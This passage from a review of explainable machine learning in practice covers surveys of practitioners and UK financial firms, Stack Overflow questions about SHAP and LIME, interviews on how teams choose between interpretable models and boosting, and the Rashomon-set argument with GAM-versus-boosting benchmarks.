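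The share who never tested fidelity is probably higher than that. The most common check, which 15 people used, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This works well for finding flaws in a model but poorly for finding explanations that misrepresent it. Doctors would have approved of an explanation in which asthma raised the pneumonia model's predicted risk, even though asthma lowered it. Another 13 ran sanity checks suited to their field, which may not have tested whether the explanation matched the model.

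Fifteen of the 34 said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Three of the nine who used only interpretable models said the same, which is odd, since an interpretable model is supposed to be its own explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues think some of this group read the question about correctness as asking about usefulness to domain experts, and the same misreading could explain these answers.

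The paper argues that people often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them. But of its 34 survey respondents, 26 said the method had helped significantly or moderately, and only one said it had not helped at all. The paper cautions that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to fill in the survey, and that Kaur and colleagues had already found that some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

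The argument and the answers could both be right, because a data scientist can learn something about the data from an explanation that never reaches anyone who makes a decision. Fifteen of the 34 had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users, and 13 had trouble fitting the method into their existing workflow.

The same paper also reports what researchers publish, which is quite different from what the respondents used. A language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. Of 25 answers checked by hand, 88% were judged correct. Only 18% of the papers were mainly about feature attribution, compared with 31% for concept-based explanations. More than three quarters proposed a new method, 11% included a study with users, and only about one in six dealt with models other than neural networks.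 A data scientist who fits gradient boosting to loan records can't apply much of this work directly, which may be part of why documentation matters more than research when people pick a tool.

### UK financial firms

Regulators can reach organisations that academic surveys miss. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) have surveyed UK financial firms about machine learning four times since 2019. The third report, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covers 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, 19 insurers and 18 international banks, and reports figures on both model types and explanation methods.

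Three quarters of the firms already used AI, and 81% of those applied an explainability method. The most popular methods were feature importance, a general ranking of the features, at 72% and SHAP at 64%. More than half of the firms used three or more methods. If the percentages for methods all refer to firms that use AI, as they appear to, at least 55% of these firms used both feature importance and SHAP.

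The regulators also counted use cases by type of model, and gradient boosting made up 32%. Transformers, the kind of model behind chatbots, came second at 10%, followed by random forests and decision trees. Linear models appeared too, but no readable type can have made up more than 10%. Taken at face value, these figures fit the approach Lundberg and Lee had in mind, which is to build a complex model and then explain its predictions.

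The 64% of firms that use SHAP includes any firm that runs it on at least one model. A bank that explains one model with SHAP counts the same as a bank that explains all of them, though the median large UK bank had 39 use cases and the median large international bank had 49. In the academic survey, where people described individual projects, at most nine of the 34 (26%) can have used SHAP in theirs. The two groups differ in many ways, but counting firms instead of projects would produce a gap by itself.

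The count of model types depends on what firms regard as AI. The Bank of England's previous survey, *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022), excluded "simple linear regression" from its definition of machine learning, by which the regulators meant any regression that does not select among features, shrink the weights or combine features into fewer dimensions. A credit scorecard built from a plain regression would fit that description, so the survey left out some of the most readable models in banking. The 2024 survey defined AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines. Firms did report linear models under this definition, but each had to decide whether a scorecard it had used for years was AI. Gradient boosting's 32% is therefore a share of what firms call AI, and its share of all the models used to judge customers is probably lower.

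The share also covers every kind of work. Operations and IT accounted for about 22% of use cases, retail banking for 11% and general insurance for 10%. Firms rated 62% of their use cases as having low materiality, meaning little effect on the business, and 16% as high. The published totals don't show whether the high-stakes systems used more readable models than the rest, the comparison relevant to Rudin's argument.

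#### How well firms think they understand their systems

The 2024 survey also asked firms how well they understood the AI they used. Among those using AI or planning to, 46% reported only partial understanding and 34% reported complete understanding, even though many had explanation tools. The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to models from outside suppliers, which firms understood less well than the ones they had built. Third parties supplied a third of all use cases and 64% of those in risk and compliance.

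"Partial understanding" is a loose category because a respondent at a bank with dozens of systems had to give one answer for all of them. An honest data scientist might choose it even for a bank that explains its models well, so the figure is better evidence of how confident firms feel than of what they know.

In 2022 firms ranked a lack of explainability and interpretability as the top risk machine learning posed to them, although they did not regard their current uses as high-risk overall. In 2024 four of the five highest-rated risks concerned data. But a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood still lists "appropriate transparency and explainability" among the top three non-regulatory constraints on adopting AI, along with safety and a shortage of skilled people.

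#### The fourth survey

The regulators published their fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. The mix of systems had changed a great deal:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
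| Firms that responded | 71 | 118 | 196 |
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Systems from third parties | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| Foundation models (2024) or generative AI (2026), as a share of systems | – | 17% | 56% |

The regulators warn that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit comparisons between years. The first sample also overrepresented larger firms and included no small fintech firms or start-ups. The categories in the last row overlap but are not the same. Still, if generative AI made up 56% of systems in 2026, all other systems, including those using gradient boosting, made up the remaining 44%. Boosting with SHAP may be as common as before on loan and claims data while making up a smaller share of what firms now call AI.

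DIGIT reports that third-party systems made up 53% of the systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier. This 81% is unrelated to the 81% of AI users that applied an explainability method in 2024. The 24% is also not a fall from the 34% that reported complete understanding in 2024, because the earlier question covered systems that firms had built themselves.

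Only 34% of respondents named limited transparency into external systems as a major constraint on adopting them, although just 24% understand such systems deeply. Some firms evidently buy systems they don't understand well and don't see this as much of an obstacle. Buying a system also limits both routes to explaining it, because a firm can't choose a readable model when the supplier has already chosen one, and it can run SHAP only if the supplier lets it query the model.

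Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. These figures are self-reported, and banks have an obvious reason to look good to their regulator, so their admissions of poor understanding are more believable than their reports of good practice.

### Questions on Stack Overflow

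People post on programming forums to get their code to work, not to satisfy a regulator. In *From Questions to Insights*, Roy, Mondal and colleagues (2025) searched Stack Overflow, the best-known of these forums, for questions posted up to July 2024 under nine tags connected with explanation tools. They found 695 questions, and 663 remained after they removed duplicates and posts that described no difficulty. Most of these were about LIME and SHAP.

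Two people sorted the questions into seven kinds of problem. On the first 50, their agreement score was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. They discussed their differences, labelled the rest independently, and reached 0.93. The researchers also surveyed 52 users of explanation tools about which problem had affected them most.

| Kind of problem | Questions (of 663) | Share with no answer | Share with an accepted answer | Named as worst (of 52 people) |
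|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the tool to a model or pipeline | 206 | 50% | 26% | 10 |
| Plots and charts | 199 | 36% | 40% | 3 |
| Compatibility with other software | 135 | 41% | 21% | 4 |
| Installation | 54 | 35% | 24% | 6 |
| Performance and resources | 45 | 44% | 29% | 5 |
| Disagreement between explanations | 14 | 21% | 36% | 19 |
| Converting or combining data | 10 | 70% | 10% | 3 |

Most of the forum questions are about software. One user found that SHAP's fast method for trees did not support a model that stacked several classifiers. Another got a SHAP plot in grey instead of red and blue. A third had separate SHAP values for each class and wanted to merge them into one set, which is partly a question about code and partly about what the merged values would mean.

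Help was unreliable. Across all seven kinds of question, about 42% had no answer and about 29% had one that the asker accepted. For installation problems that were solved, the median wait was 35 hours. This fits the academic survey, where 13 of 34 people had trouble fitting a method into their workflow and more than half had chosen one because it was easy to use or well documented. Of the 52 users, 29 strongly agreed that better documentation would make the tools easier to use, the highest number for any of the twelve suggested improvements. If getting a tool to run takes days, it is sensible to choose the one with the best documentation, regardless of how faithful its explanations are.

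#### Why disagreement is rare on the forum and first in the survey

Disagreement between explanations accounts for 2.1% of the questions, but 19 of the 52 users (36.5%) named it as the problem that affected them most. The paper's abstract lists it among the most prevalent problems, although it ranks sixth of seven in the forum count.

Roy and colleagues suggest that people discover that explanations conflict only after they get the tools running. This is plausible, because someone has to run both SHAP and LIME to see them disagree. But the forum itself could also produce much of the gap. A question about an error message has a definite answer that someone else can test. It is harder to ask which of two explanations to believe on a site for programming problems, and a data scientist might ask a colleague instead. Many people may never notice a disagreement because they run only one tool.

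The categories add some uncertainty because each question got only one label, and the "performance and resources" group included mismatched LIME probabilities and inconsistent SHAP statistics as well as slow code. Some of those questions could count as disagreement between explanations. But counting all 45 questions in the group that way would raise disagreement to only 9%, so the labels can't explain the whole difference.

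Some of the disagreements may come from differences between models rather than faults in the tools. The paper's example of a disagreement is a question about whether a neural network and a random forest should rank variables in the same order. Correct explanations of two different models can differ, as with the heart-attack models that Salih and colleagues trained. A later section covers why two tools can conflict on the same model.

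One weakness of the survey is that respondents chose from a list of problems the researchers had named and described, which may have reminded them of problems they would not have raised themselves. When respondents could say in their own words what single thing they would change, 23.1% asked for easier use and installation, 17.3% for better visualisation and 15.4% for a way to handle inconsistent explanations, so disagreement between explanations ranked third.

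Most of the 52 were not data scientists either. Nineteen were academics, 16 were machine-learning engineers or consultants, and only four called themselves data analysts or scientists. The researchers recruited 39 of them through Facebook groups and LinkedIn and the rest through personal contacts. Eighteen had two years' experience or less. The results suggest that a forum count badly understates how much disagreement bothers people who use these tools, but they don't establish that a third of working data scientists regard it as their main difficulty.

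#### What a forum leaves out

People post questions on forums when they have trouble with a tool, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how many people use it. A popular tool that worked perfectly would generate no questions. SHAP and LIME dominate the sample partly because people use them and partly because they have to work with many kinds of model, each with its own software and data format, which leads to compatibility problems.

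Readable models barely appear in this record. All nine tags were for post-hoc methods, so the sample would not have included a data scientist struggling to choose the cut-offs for a scorecard or to decide how many pair terms to keep in an EBM. Someone who had fitted and printed a short decision tree would have had no explanation tool to ask about.

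## How teams choose a method, as told in interviews

Four interview studies come closest to explaining why teams choose a method. Researchers have to ask for these reasons because forum questions show that a tool gave trouble, but rarely why the data scientist picked it or whether the team considered a short decision tree instead.

Hong and colleagues interviewed practitioners in many industries for an average of 52 minutes each, and sorted the people around a model into builders, breakers and consumers. In *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) asked practitioners, most of whom work in Germany, how they define explainability, what gets in its way and what they trade it against. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) asked finance professionals to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed,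 then defend their ranking. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed doctors and policy researchers who use explanation tools themselves for *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*.

| Study | People | Setting | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 22 | 20 companies in banking, health, software and other fields | 17 data scientists or machine-learning engineers |
| Habiba and colleagues | 14 | 11 companies, nine of them German | 8 data scientists; also architects, engineers and safety or ethics staff |
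| Evite and colleagues | 20 | 15 banks, suppliers and consultancies, mostly European | Mainly managers and analysts; two developers |
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | 26 | Medicine and financial policy | 14 doctors who also do research; 12 policy researchers |

The interviews in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* are about text models and belong with the later account of language models.

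### Who the interviewees were

The four studies interviewed 82 people, most of them found through acquaintances, professional networks and referrals. Hong and colleagues invited contacts who had dealt with interpretability or had to communicate their models' results to others. Everyone in Lakkaraju and colleagues' sample had already used tools such as LIME and SHAP. A team that fits a boosting model, releases it and never explains it would probably not appear in any of the studies, so we can't tell from the interviews how common such teams are. Small firms are probably underrepresented too, since some of the models that Hong and colleagues heard about have millions of users a day.

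The counts may also misstate how common an obstacle is. When ten of Habiba and colleagues' 14 interviewees name an obstacle, the other four may face it too but not have thought of it in a conversation of under an hour. The interviewees had also just seen slides on explainability and how to specify requirements for it, which may have suggested some of their answers.

People in interviews report what they believe they do, which may differ from what they actually do. Evite and colleagues warn that these accounts cannot be verified and may leave out failures such as abandoned projects. Researchers have rarely observed the work directly. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of how companies handle fairness, privacy, safety and explainability. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants.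 Only three used contextual inquiry, in which the researcher observes people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia.

Interviews are therefore good evidence that a reason for choosing a method exists, and poor evidence of how often it decides the matter.

### Features before models

The following project is a composite of steps that interviewees at different firms described, and it shows how their reasons for choosing a method fit together. A bank uses a logistic regression to approve personal loans. Its managers want to lend to more people without taking on more risk than the bank accepts, so they ask a data scientist to build a better model.

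Before building a model, some data scientists go through the data dictionary, the document that records what each column contains, with the business staff. A principal data scientist in banking told Hong and colleagues that he typically started projects this way, asking clients to explain in their own words what drove the outcome and which variables did or did not apply. Another interviewee called this work "the first step toward making interpretable models".

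Understandable features matter as much for a post-hoc explanation as for a readable model. Suppose a data scientist replaces six columns about late payments with one index that predicts slightly better but that nobody else at the bank can define. A scorecard that uses the index is then no easier to understand than a SHAP chart that includes it. Several data scientists in Hong and colleagues' study weighed this loss of clarity whenever they added, dropped, rescaled or combined features.

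Data scientists don't all agree on what helps make a model explainable. One told Habiba and colleagues that principal component analysis was part of the process. This technique replaces the original columns with weighted mixtures of them. It can show which columns account for most of the variation in the data, but a mixture of income, age and account balance has no everyday name, so a model built on such mixtures is harder to interpret.

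Compliance staff also get involved early. A data engineer at a major bank described having to convince a model risk officer that the bank needed the model and that it would not introduce bias, and having to explain whom it would affect. In his experience, designing the features with the compliance team made it easier to gain their trust when they validated the model.

By now everyone at the composite bank may have agreed that the new model must be explainable, but the loan officers, the auditors and the data scientist could each mean something different by that. Habiba and colleagues found that definitions varied with people's jobs. Five of the 14 interviewees spoke of transparency and trust, and six of understanding how a system had reached a decision. Some data scientists used that understanding mainly for debugging. Only one person, an architect of self-driving systems, defined explainability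 in terms of safety and avoiding bias against people.

### The model to beat

None of the four studies counts the models that teams start from. The composite bank defaults to the regression it already runs, which is probably typical of regulated lending. Evite and colleagues note that linear scorecards, decision trees and rule lists remain common in credit risk because they are easy to audit. For pricing, insurers similarly default to generalized linear models, the family that includes logistic regression.

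When a team already has a model, the data scientist has to show that a particular new one is enough better to be worth the trouble of switching, rather than compare readable models and black boxes in the abstract. Hong and colleagues found that comparing models, often a new one against a legacy one, was among the most frequent tasks their interviewees described. They found no established method or common set of tools for it.

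A data scientist at a bank improvises by fitting a new regression and a gradient-boosting model to the same data and comparing their scores. She and the loan officers then write test cases, using applicants for whom the answer should be obvious, and check that both models get them right. A doctor who builds mortality models said his team looked beyond overall accuracy for "catastrophic misclassification", such as failing to treat a critical patient. Someone who knows the field has to decide which errors are catastrophic.

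She also ranks the features by importance, mostly to check whether the list is plausible. The head of a consulting firm told Hong and colleagues that the top features are usually banal. He found the interesting ones around fifth or sixth place, where clients might see something new that they could influence. Missed payments at the top of the bank's list would surprise no one, but how often a customer logs in to the bank's app might surprise someone. Evite and colleagues heard about one credit model that used this feature.

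When a single prediction looks wrong, a data scientist may try LIME or SHAP. Many of Hong and colleagues' interviewees had experimented with them and were generally uneasy about them. A principal data scientist in banking found LIME "highly volatile" because its results varied widely between runs, depending on the random seed and the features. SHAP gave him consistent results, but he added that he was not saying this was good enough. His caution was reasonable, because a method can return the same wrong answer every time. Still, a data scientist who has to defend a chart to auditors can't use one that changes when she reruns the method, so consistency may explain part of SHAP's lead over LIME.

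Between a simple model and an unrestricted one, teams can choose a model with limits on how its predictions change as an input changes. A head of machine learning who oversaw more than 50 models gave the example of a model that scores students, in which a higher grade average or a better law-school test score can never lower a student's score. The rest of the model can be as complicated as needed. Users get a guarantee they can state in one sentence, and she found that this was often what they needed to trust the model. The bank could apply a similar constraint to missed payments. If the constraint makes the predictions much worse, however, the team has to find out why the data contradict common sense, and she said there were no very good tools for that.

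### Why teams keep the simple model

Some colleagues don't want a black box at all. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees said many people in his organisation were still "scared" to adopt one. A senior data scientist working on a model for intensive care thought clinicians would never want to use unexplained predictions. Both objections come from outside the data science team and apply before anyone has compared test scores.

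The objection is stronger when a team is used to another method. A developer at a bank in Asia told Evite and colleagues that a business team could not follow SHAP plots because its members were "so used to the regression coefficients". But regression coefficients are also hard to interpret, as the loan example showed, and a team that has read them for years may be comfortable with them and still misread them.

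Regulation alone can decide which method a team uses. Two project managers at the same bank told Evite and colleagues that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black-box models, such as neural networks or complex boosting, in decision-making. They were describing their dealings with supervisors, not quoting a law. UK firms, which answer to other regulators, reported gradient boosting as their most common type of AI model in 2024. But if everyone at a bank believes that supervisors forbid boosting, nobody will propose it, and the bank will never find out whether the supervisors would have approved it.

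Some rules require explainability without requiring a simple model. A consultant who certifies AI systems described financial services as "regulated to death" and said that a system without explainability would not get approval. That demand allows either a simple model or a boosting model with SHAP, which provides explanations of a kind. Four people interviewed by Habiba and colleagues also called explainability a legal or regulatory requirement, and two of them said they met it with tools that included SHAP. A team's choice may depend more on whether it reads the law as requiring a readable model or only an explanation than on how strict the law is.

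The evidence that simple models are easier to maintain is indirect. One of the project managers who reported the ban on black boxes described checking models every quarter for warning signs such as a dip in the input data. He considered accuracy a solved problem because the models his bank allowed were "super stable and predictable". Evite and colleagues also cite earlier research in which organisations worried that a more complex model would require a long and costly approval process with their supervisors. A team that keeps its regression avoids some of this work and expense, though nobody in the four studies quantified the savings.

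Finally, some projects don't need the best predictions. Their purpose is to learn what is related to an outcome, which a model that people can read shows directly. A data scientist at a social media company told Hong and colleagues about a model that predicted which users would return. His team wanted it to be reasonably accurate, but they built it to learn which parts of the product were associated with users returning. Another interviewee had modelled surgeons' future performance to learn what drives it.

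### Why teams choose boosting and SHAP

The strongest argument for a complex model is that it may predict better, and many organisations won't consider a system that predicts badly. Evite and colleagues concluded that finance professionals require a system to be accurate and compliant before they consider its other merits. Ease of understanding then determines whether colleagues will use it. These interviews are weaker evidence about loan models than they appear, because several interviewees worked with chatbots or document search, where "accurate" meant that an answer matched its source. Some participants, though, would have accepted some loss of accuracy for a model people could understand.

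People who build models commonly believe that making a model explainable reduces its accuracy. In Habiba and colleagues' study, seven of the 14 interviewees said they give up accuracy for explainability. One said that "we have to scale down to make it explainable". The interviews don't include paired test scores that would show how much accuracy they gave up, and benchmarks are needed to test whether the belief is right.

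Sometimes the case for a method is financial. The developer whose business colleagues wanted coefficients had built a black-box credit model for pre-approving customers. He said it increased the bank's credit card base by 40% and brought in about $5 million in transactions while staying within the risk the bank accepted. The model also used unusual data, such as app logins and cash machine withdrawals, so a regression with the same data might have achieved much of the growth. The interview includes no such comparison, and a manager who sees a 40% increase is unlikely to ask for one.

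A team's history with its auditors also matters. The principal data scientist in banking said it took time to gain the trust of the groups that oversee models, including legal, compliance and fair-lending staff. He gave them plots and other material to help them explain his work to their own superiors. As they became more comfortable, his team gained more freedom over which types of model it could use and how closely it had to monitor them. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations build trust between people as well as in a model. Two banks under the same rules could therefore reach different decisions because only one has auditors who have seen SHAP plots before.

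Explaining a model can be almost optional where regulators ask for little. An executive at an AI supplier told Evite and colleagues that regulation in his region was still weak and that he didn't really get questions about how his models worked.

Convenience also matters. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, more than half of the post-hoc users gave ease or documentation as a reason, and the interviews suggest that the alternatives are less convenient. A developer at a European bank said that finding a counterfactual means "a very expensive search if it's a big model". A project manager at the same bank said that running explanations had not caused major costs at its small scale, and that during development nobody minded leaving a job to run overnight.

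At the composite bank, the boosting model has the better score and the audit department has approved a boosting model before, so the data scientist chooses boosting and will explain it with SHAP. At the bank where staff believe supervisors forbid boosting, the same project would have ended with a revised regression.

### Explaining the model to colleagues

Ten of the 14 interviewees in Habiba and colleagues' study named communication with non-technical people as a challenge, more than named anything else. Seven complained that there was no standard approach. In a summary of what each person did, the researchers recorded "no standard practices" for eight of the 14. Two of those eight mentioned SHAP or Shapley values elsewhere in their interviews, so the label doesn't mean that the eight did nothing. They seem to have decided case by case.

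Teams used SHAP and LIME mainly for technical staff and legal specialists, and built their own solutions for end users. One data scientist made custom dashboards for different audiences because no ready-made product did the job. The developer with the credit card model made what he called a "translation layer". He went through the SHAP plots by hand and sorted the features into three categories (linear, inverse and complex) that matched how the business team already thought.

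His solution conveyed the model to the business team but left out a great deal. For the bank, it would list missed payments as linear and income as inverse, which is roughly what the signs of regression coefficients would have shown. Anything else the boosting model had learned, such as an interaction between the two features, would be left out or listed as "complex". The bank's staff would then picture a much simpler model than the one they were using. Evite and colleagues report no test of whether the business team could predict the model's behaviour from the categories.

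Readers of the original charts also simplify them. All 26 people interviewed by Lakkaraju and colleagues said they concentrated on the top five to eight features behind a prediction, and 21 also looked at whether certain features pushed the prediction up or down. Someone who reads a 30-feature model this way skips most of the SHAP bars. The effects of the skipped features may cancel out, or together they may outweigh the top feature.

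Despite their unusual expertise, none of these readers understood the technical details of any method they used except LIME, which 11 understood. All but two disliked having no measure of how accurate an explanation was. One said they worried constantly about relying on a wrong explanation or ignoring a right one. LIME's inventors had suggested reporting such a measure, so one was available in principle, at least for LIME.

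The 26 interviewees' main complaint was that they couldn't ask follow-up questions. Twenty-four raised the idea of an interactive dialogue before the interviewer did, and many imagined questioning the model as they would question a colleague about a diagnosis. This finding calls for some caution because the paper goes on to propose a dialogue system, and people can easily be enthusiastic about a tool that doesn't yet exist. The interviewees also had a more modest request that wouldn't require dialogue. Twenty-one were dissatisfied with how little the tools could show about subgroups of patients or applicants, as opposed to a single case or the whole model.

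Some teams already use language models to put explanations into words. A manager at an AI supplier told Evite and colleagues that this makes Shapley values "more humanly understandable". An executive at another supplier stressed that someone has to keep checking the results by hand. He warned that a fluent explanation may have little to do with the input.

Teams can also help readers by changing which features they see. The data scientist working on intensive care told Hong and colleagues that a list of the top ten features didn't help doctors if they could do nothing about them. The doctors named five things they always look at, and the prediction had to come with those five. This makes the display more useful, but if the model relied mostly on a sixth feature, a chart of the doctors' five would summarize the patient's condition and explain the prediction poorly.

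### Requests after launch

After the composite bank puts the model into service, some of the predictions look strange, and the cause may lie outside the model. A lead data scientist at a software company recalled being told by a colleague to run a model with the parameters from last time. He couldn't tell whether the fault was in the model or in the system around it, and called finding out "the grueling part". Scorecards and SHAP charts don't show whether their input data is correct. If an upstream system starts recording income in thousands, either one will faithfully explain a prediction based on the wrong income.

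Then applicants and loan officers start asking about refusals. Hong and colleagues found that people request explanations of individual decisions most often after deployment. The bank's loan officers want to know what would turn a refusal into an approval. To answer them, the data scientist needs a counterfactual method, which no one had planned for and which may be slow on a large model.

A team's choice of method depends partly on when it receives a request for an explanation. Before launch, the team could have built a model that loan officers can read. After launch, that would mean repeating the tests, the audit and the release, so a post-hoc explanation tool is the only option left that takes little work. A team can therefore end up using such a tool without ever having compared the two approaches. Habiba and colleagues also noted that requirements which emerge after deployment are hard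 to meet, and they called for ways to specify them beforehand.

The bank may also not want to give a full answer. Nine of Habiba and colleagues' 14 interviewees named a trade-off between explainability and security and privacy, more than named accuracy or any other trade-off. One described a model that detects fraudulent car insurance claims. If the insurer explains in detail why it flagged a claim, fraudsters learn what to change next time. He accepted that customers might still be owed some explanation. Security also matters when choosing a model, though researchers argue mostly about accuracy. A printed scorecard reveals the entire system, far more than a single counterfactual, which shows one point on the decision boundary. That could give a fraud team reason to avoid readable models, or at least to keep them secret.

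### Time, incentives and ownership

Many of these difficulties come from how companies organise the work. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed reported that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Responsible-AI practitioners often have to work within timelines and budgets set by model developers or product teams. Companies assign their engineers and data scientists to the core model first, which leaves little capacity for interpretability, especially at start-ups. Managers often resist requests for explanations that would cost money or delay a launch.

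These findings also cover fairness and privacy, and some of the best-documented cases aren't about explanations, but the findings closely fit the composite project. The bank's data scientist has a deadline for the model and none for the explanation. She can make a SHAP chart in an afternoon once the software works. It would take her weeks to redesign features with the loan officers, compare a constrained model with an unconstrained one, and find out whether colleagues understand the result, and nobody would judge her on that work.

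Some practitioners in the review feared that, under this pressure, their work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees described thoroughly investigating a model as necessary due diligence, even when no customer asked for it. A few others implied that including an explanation could reassure people even if it didn't explain any particular decision. A chart made to reassure people doesn't need to be read, so its author has little reason to check it.

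Deng and colleagues found many reports that data scientists lack training in presenting SHAP or LIME results to managers, designers and compliance staff. People with legal or design backgrounds struggle to turn a policy into instructions an engineer can follow. More than 120 of the studies mentioned insufficient expertise or training of some kind.

The review also reports progress from mostly improvised interpretability work in studies published before 2022 to explicit goals, internal audits and job descriptions that include the task in studies since 2023. Part of this change may be due to who gets interviewed, since researchers want to talk to people who hold such jobs. Deng and colleagues cite the German interviews as an example of formalised requirements and practices. Habiba and colleagues heard about legal and internal requirements, but concluded that industry still lacks a standard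 framework, and half of their interviewees complained about this lack. The demand for explanations seems to have become more formal faster than the methods for meeting it.

The review also found that it was often unclear who was responsible for documentation, and that documentation was hard to keep up to date while models changed quickly. It recommends named roles, dedicated staff and a route for raising concerns. At the composite bank, the data scientist built the SHAP chart, the audit department approved it, and the loan officers use it. No one is responsible for checking whether its "linear" and "inverse" labels are still correct if the model is retrained next year.

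Companies do respond to regulation, including rules that are only expected, and to visible demand from customers, according to the review. In two of the studies it covers, explainability work gained support inside the organisation once customers were asking for it. The bank's data scientist may therefore get her extra weeks once the boosting model is already making decisions and enough loan officers have complained about refusals they can't explain.

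## How much accuracy an interpretable model costs

Half of the practitioners Habiba and colleagues interviewed said they gave up accuracy for explainability, and many writers also believe that interpretable models predict less well. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) describes this trade-off for lenders. Logistic regression is easy to interpret but may predict less well, so tree ensembles such as XGBoost have become more popular. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* describes a similar trade-off for governments that use neural networks. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, accept that an interpretable model may be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere, but they reject post-hoc explanations as "fool's gold" and would rather face the loss openly.

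Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. Her view and Babic and Cohen's could both be right, because interpretable models may lose accuracy on particular datasets even if the loss isn't inevitable. A data scientist needs to know how often this loss occurs and how large it is.

A large enough set of boosted trees can reproduce any scorecard and can also represent patterns that a scorecard can't, so it can always fit the training data on past applicants at least as well. This advantage may disappear with new applicants, because a flexible model also learns patterns that arose by chance.

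### Why one of the best models may be simple

Very different models often score almost equally well on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes in different ways. The Rashomon set is the set of all models that are about as accurate as the best one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as:

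R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

F is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L(f) is the average error of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error the data scientist will tolerate.

In the loan example, the model that has learned all four risks has an average squared error of 0.1525. The best additive model without an interaction is off by five percentage points in every case, which adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the error. This additive model is in the Rashomon set if θ is 0.005 but not if θ is 0.001.

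Semenova and colleagues argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. If 1% of the models in a complex class of 100,000 are near-best, a simple class of 526 models drawn at random from it would include at least one near-best model more than 99% of the time. If only 0.1% were near-best, the simple class would need over 5,000 models for the same assurance.

Scorecards aren't a random draw from all possible models, and Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial. They also prove a more realistic version, which assumes that every near-best complex model has a simple model close to it and that models close together have similar errors. The first assumption can easily fail. If the outcome depends on three features jointly, there may be no additive model near the best complex one.

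Data scientists also can't use the theory to determine whether a particular dataset qualifies. One of the main theorems depends on errors over all future cases, which nobody can observe. Proving that a good simple model exists doesn't produce the model, either. Finding the best scorecard with whole-number points, or the best small tree, can be NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case.

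Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods first as a quick check. If they all score about the same without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. This is only a hint, since a random forest and a boosting model could score about the same because both have learned an interaction that a scorecard would miss.

#### Why noise helps the simple model

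Noise is whatever affects the recorded outcome but isn't in the features, such as a borrower's later illness or a clerical error. Suppose the lender had recorded the wrong outcome for a random 20% of its past loans. All four default rates would move towards 50%, and the differences between them would shrink to 60% of their original size. The additive model would then be off by three points instead of five, and its extra error would fall from 0.0025 to 0.0009. The model would then be in the Rashomon set even when θ is 0.001.

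*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes another mechanism, which works through the data scientist's choices. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next. Complex models overfit to the noise, so a data scientist who checks them on held-out data will tend to move to a simpler class. In that class, a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that this can happen even if a complex process generated the data.

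Lending, health and criminal justice all involve predicting what people will do or what will happen to them, and the data is usually noisy. If the theory is right, interpretable models should do well in these fields and worse on data about machines or physical processes.

### Additive models against gradient boosting

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After extensive tuning, which took 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. A model therefore doesn't have to be a black box to predict well, though a black box may still do better on some datasets. Three of the researchers had helped develop IGANN, a neural-network GAM that performed well in the comparison.

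A newer benchmark gives a clearer idea of the gap. In *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov-Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026) propose their own model but also compare the EBM with LightGBM, a popular gradient-boosting program. They tuned LightGBM over 12 combinations of settings and left the EBM at its defaults, which probably favours LightGBM.

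| Task | Measure | EBM | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 yes/no tasks | Average AUC (higher is better) | 0.895 | 0.894 |
| 11 tasks with three or more classes | Average accuracy (higher is better) | 78.2% | 77.2% |
| House prices near Seattle, one test split | Root mean squared error (lower is better) | $105,300 | $100,600 |

The two models did equally well on AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a loan that defaulted, above a random negative one. LightGBM ranked somewhat better on log-loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, but the differences in rank were small enough to be due to chance.

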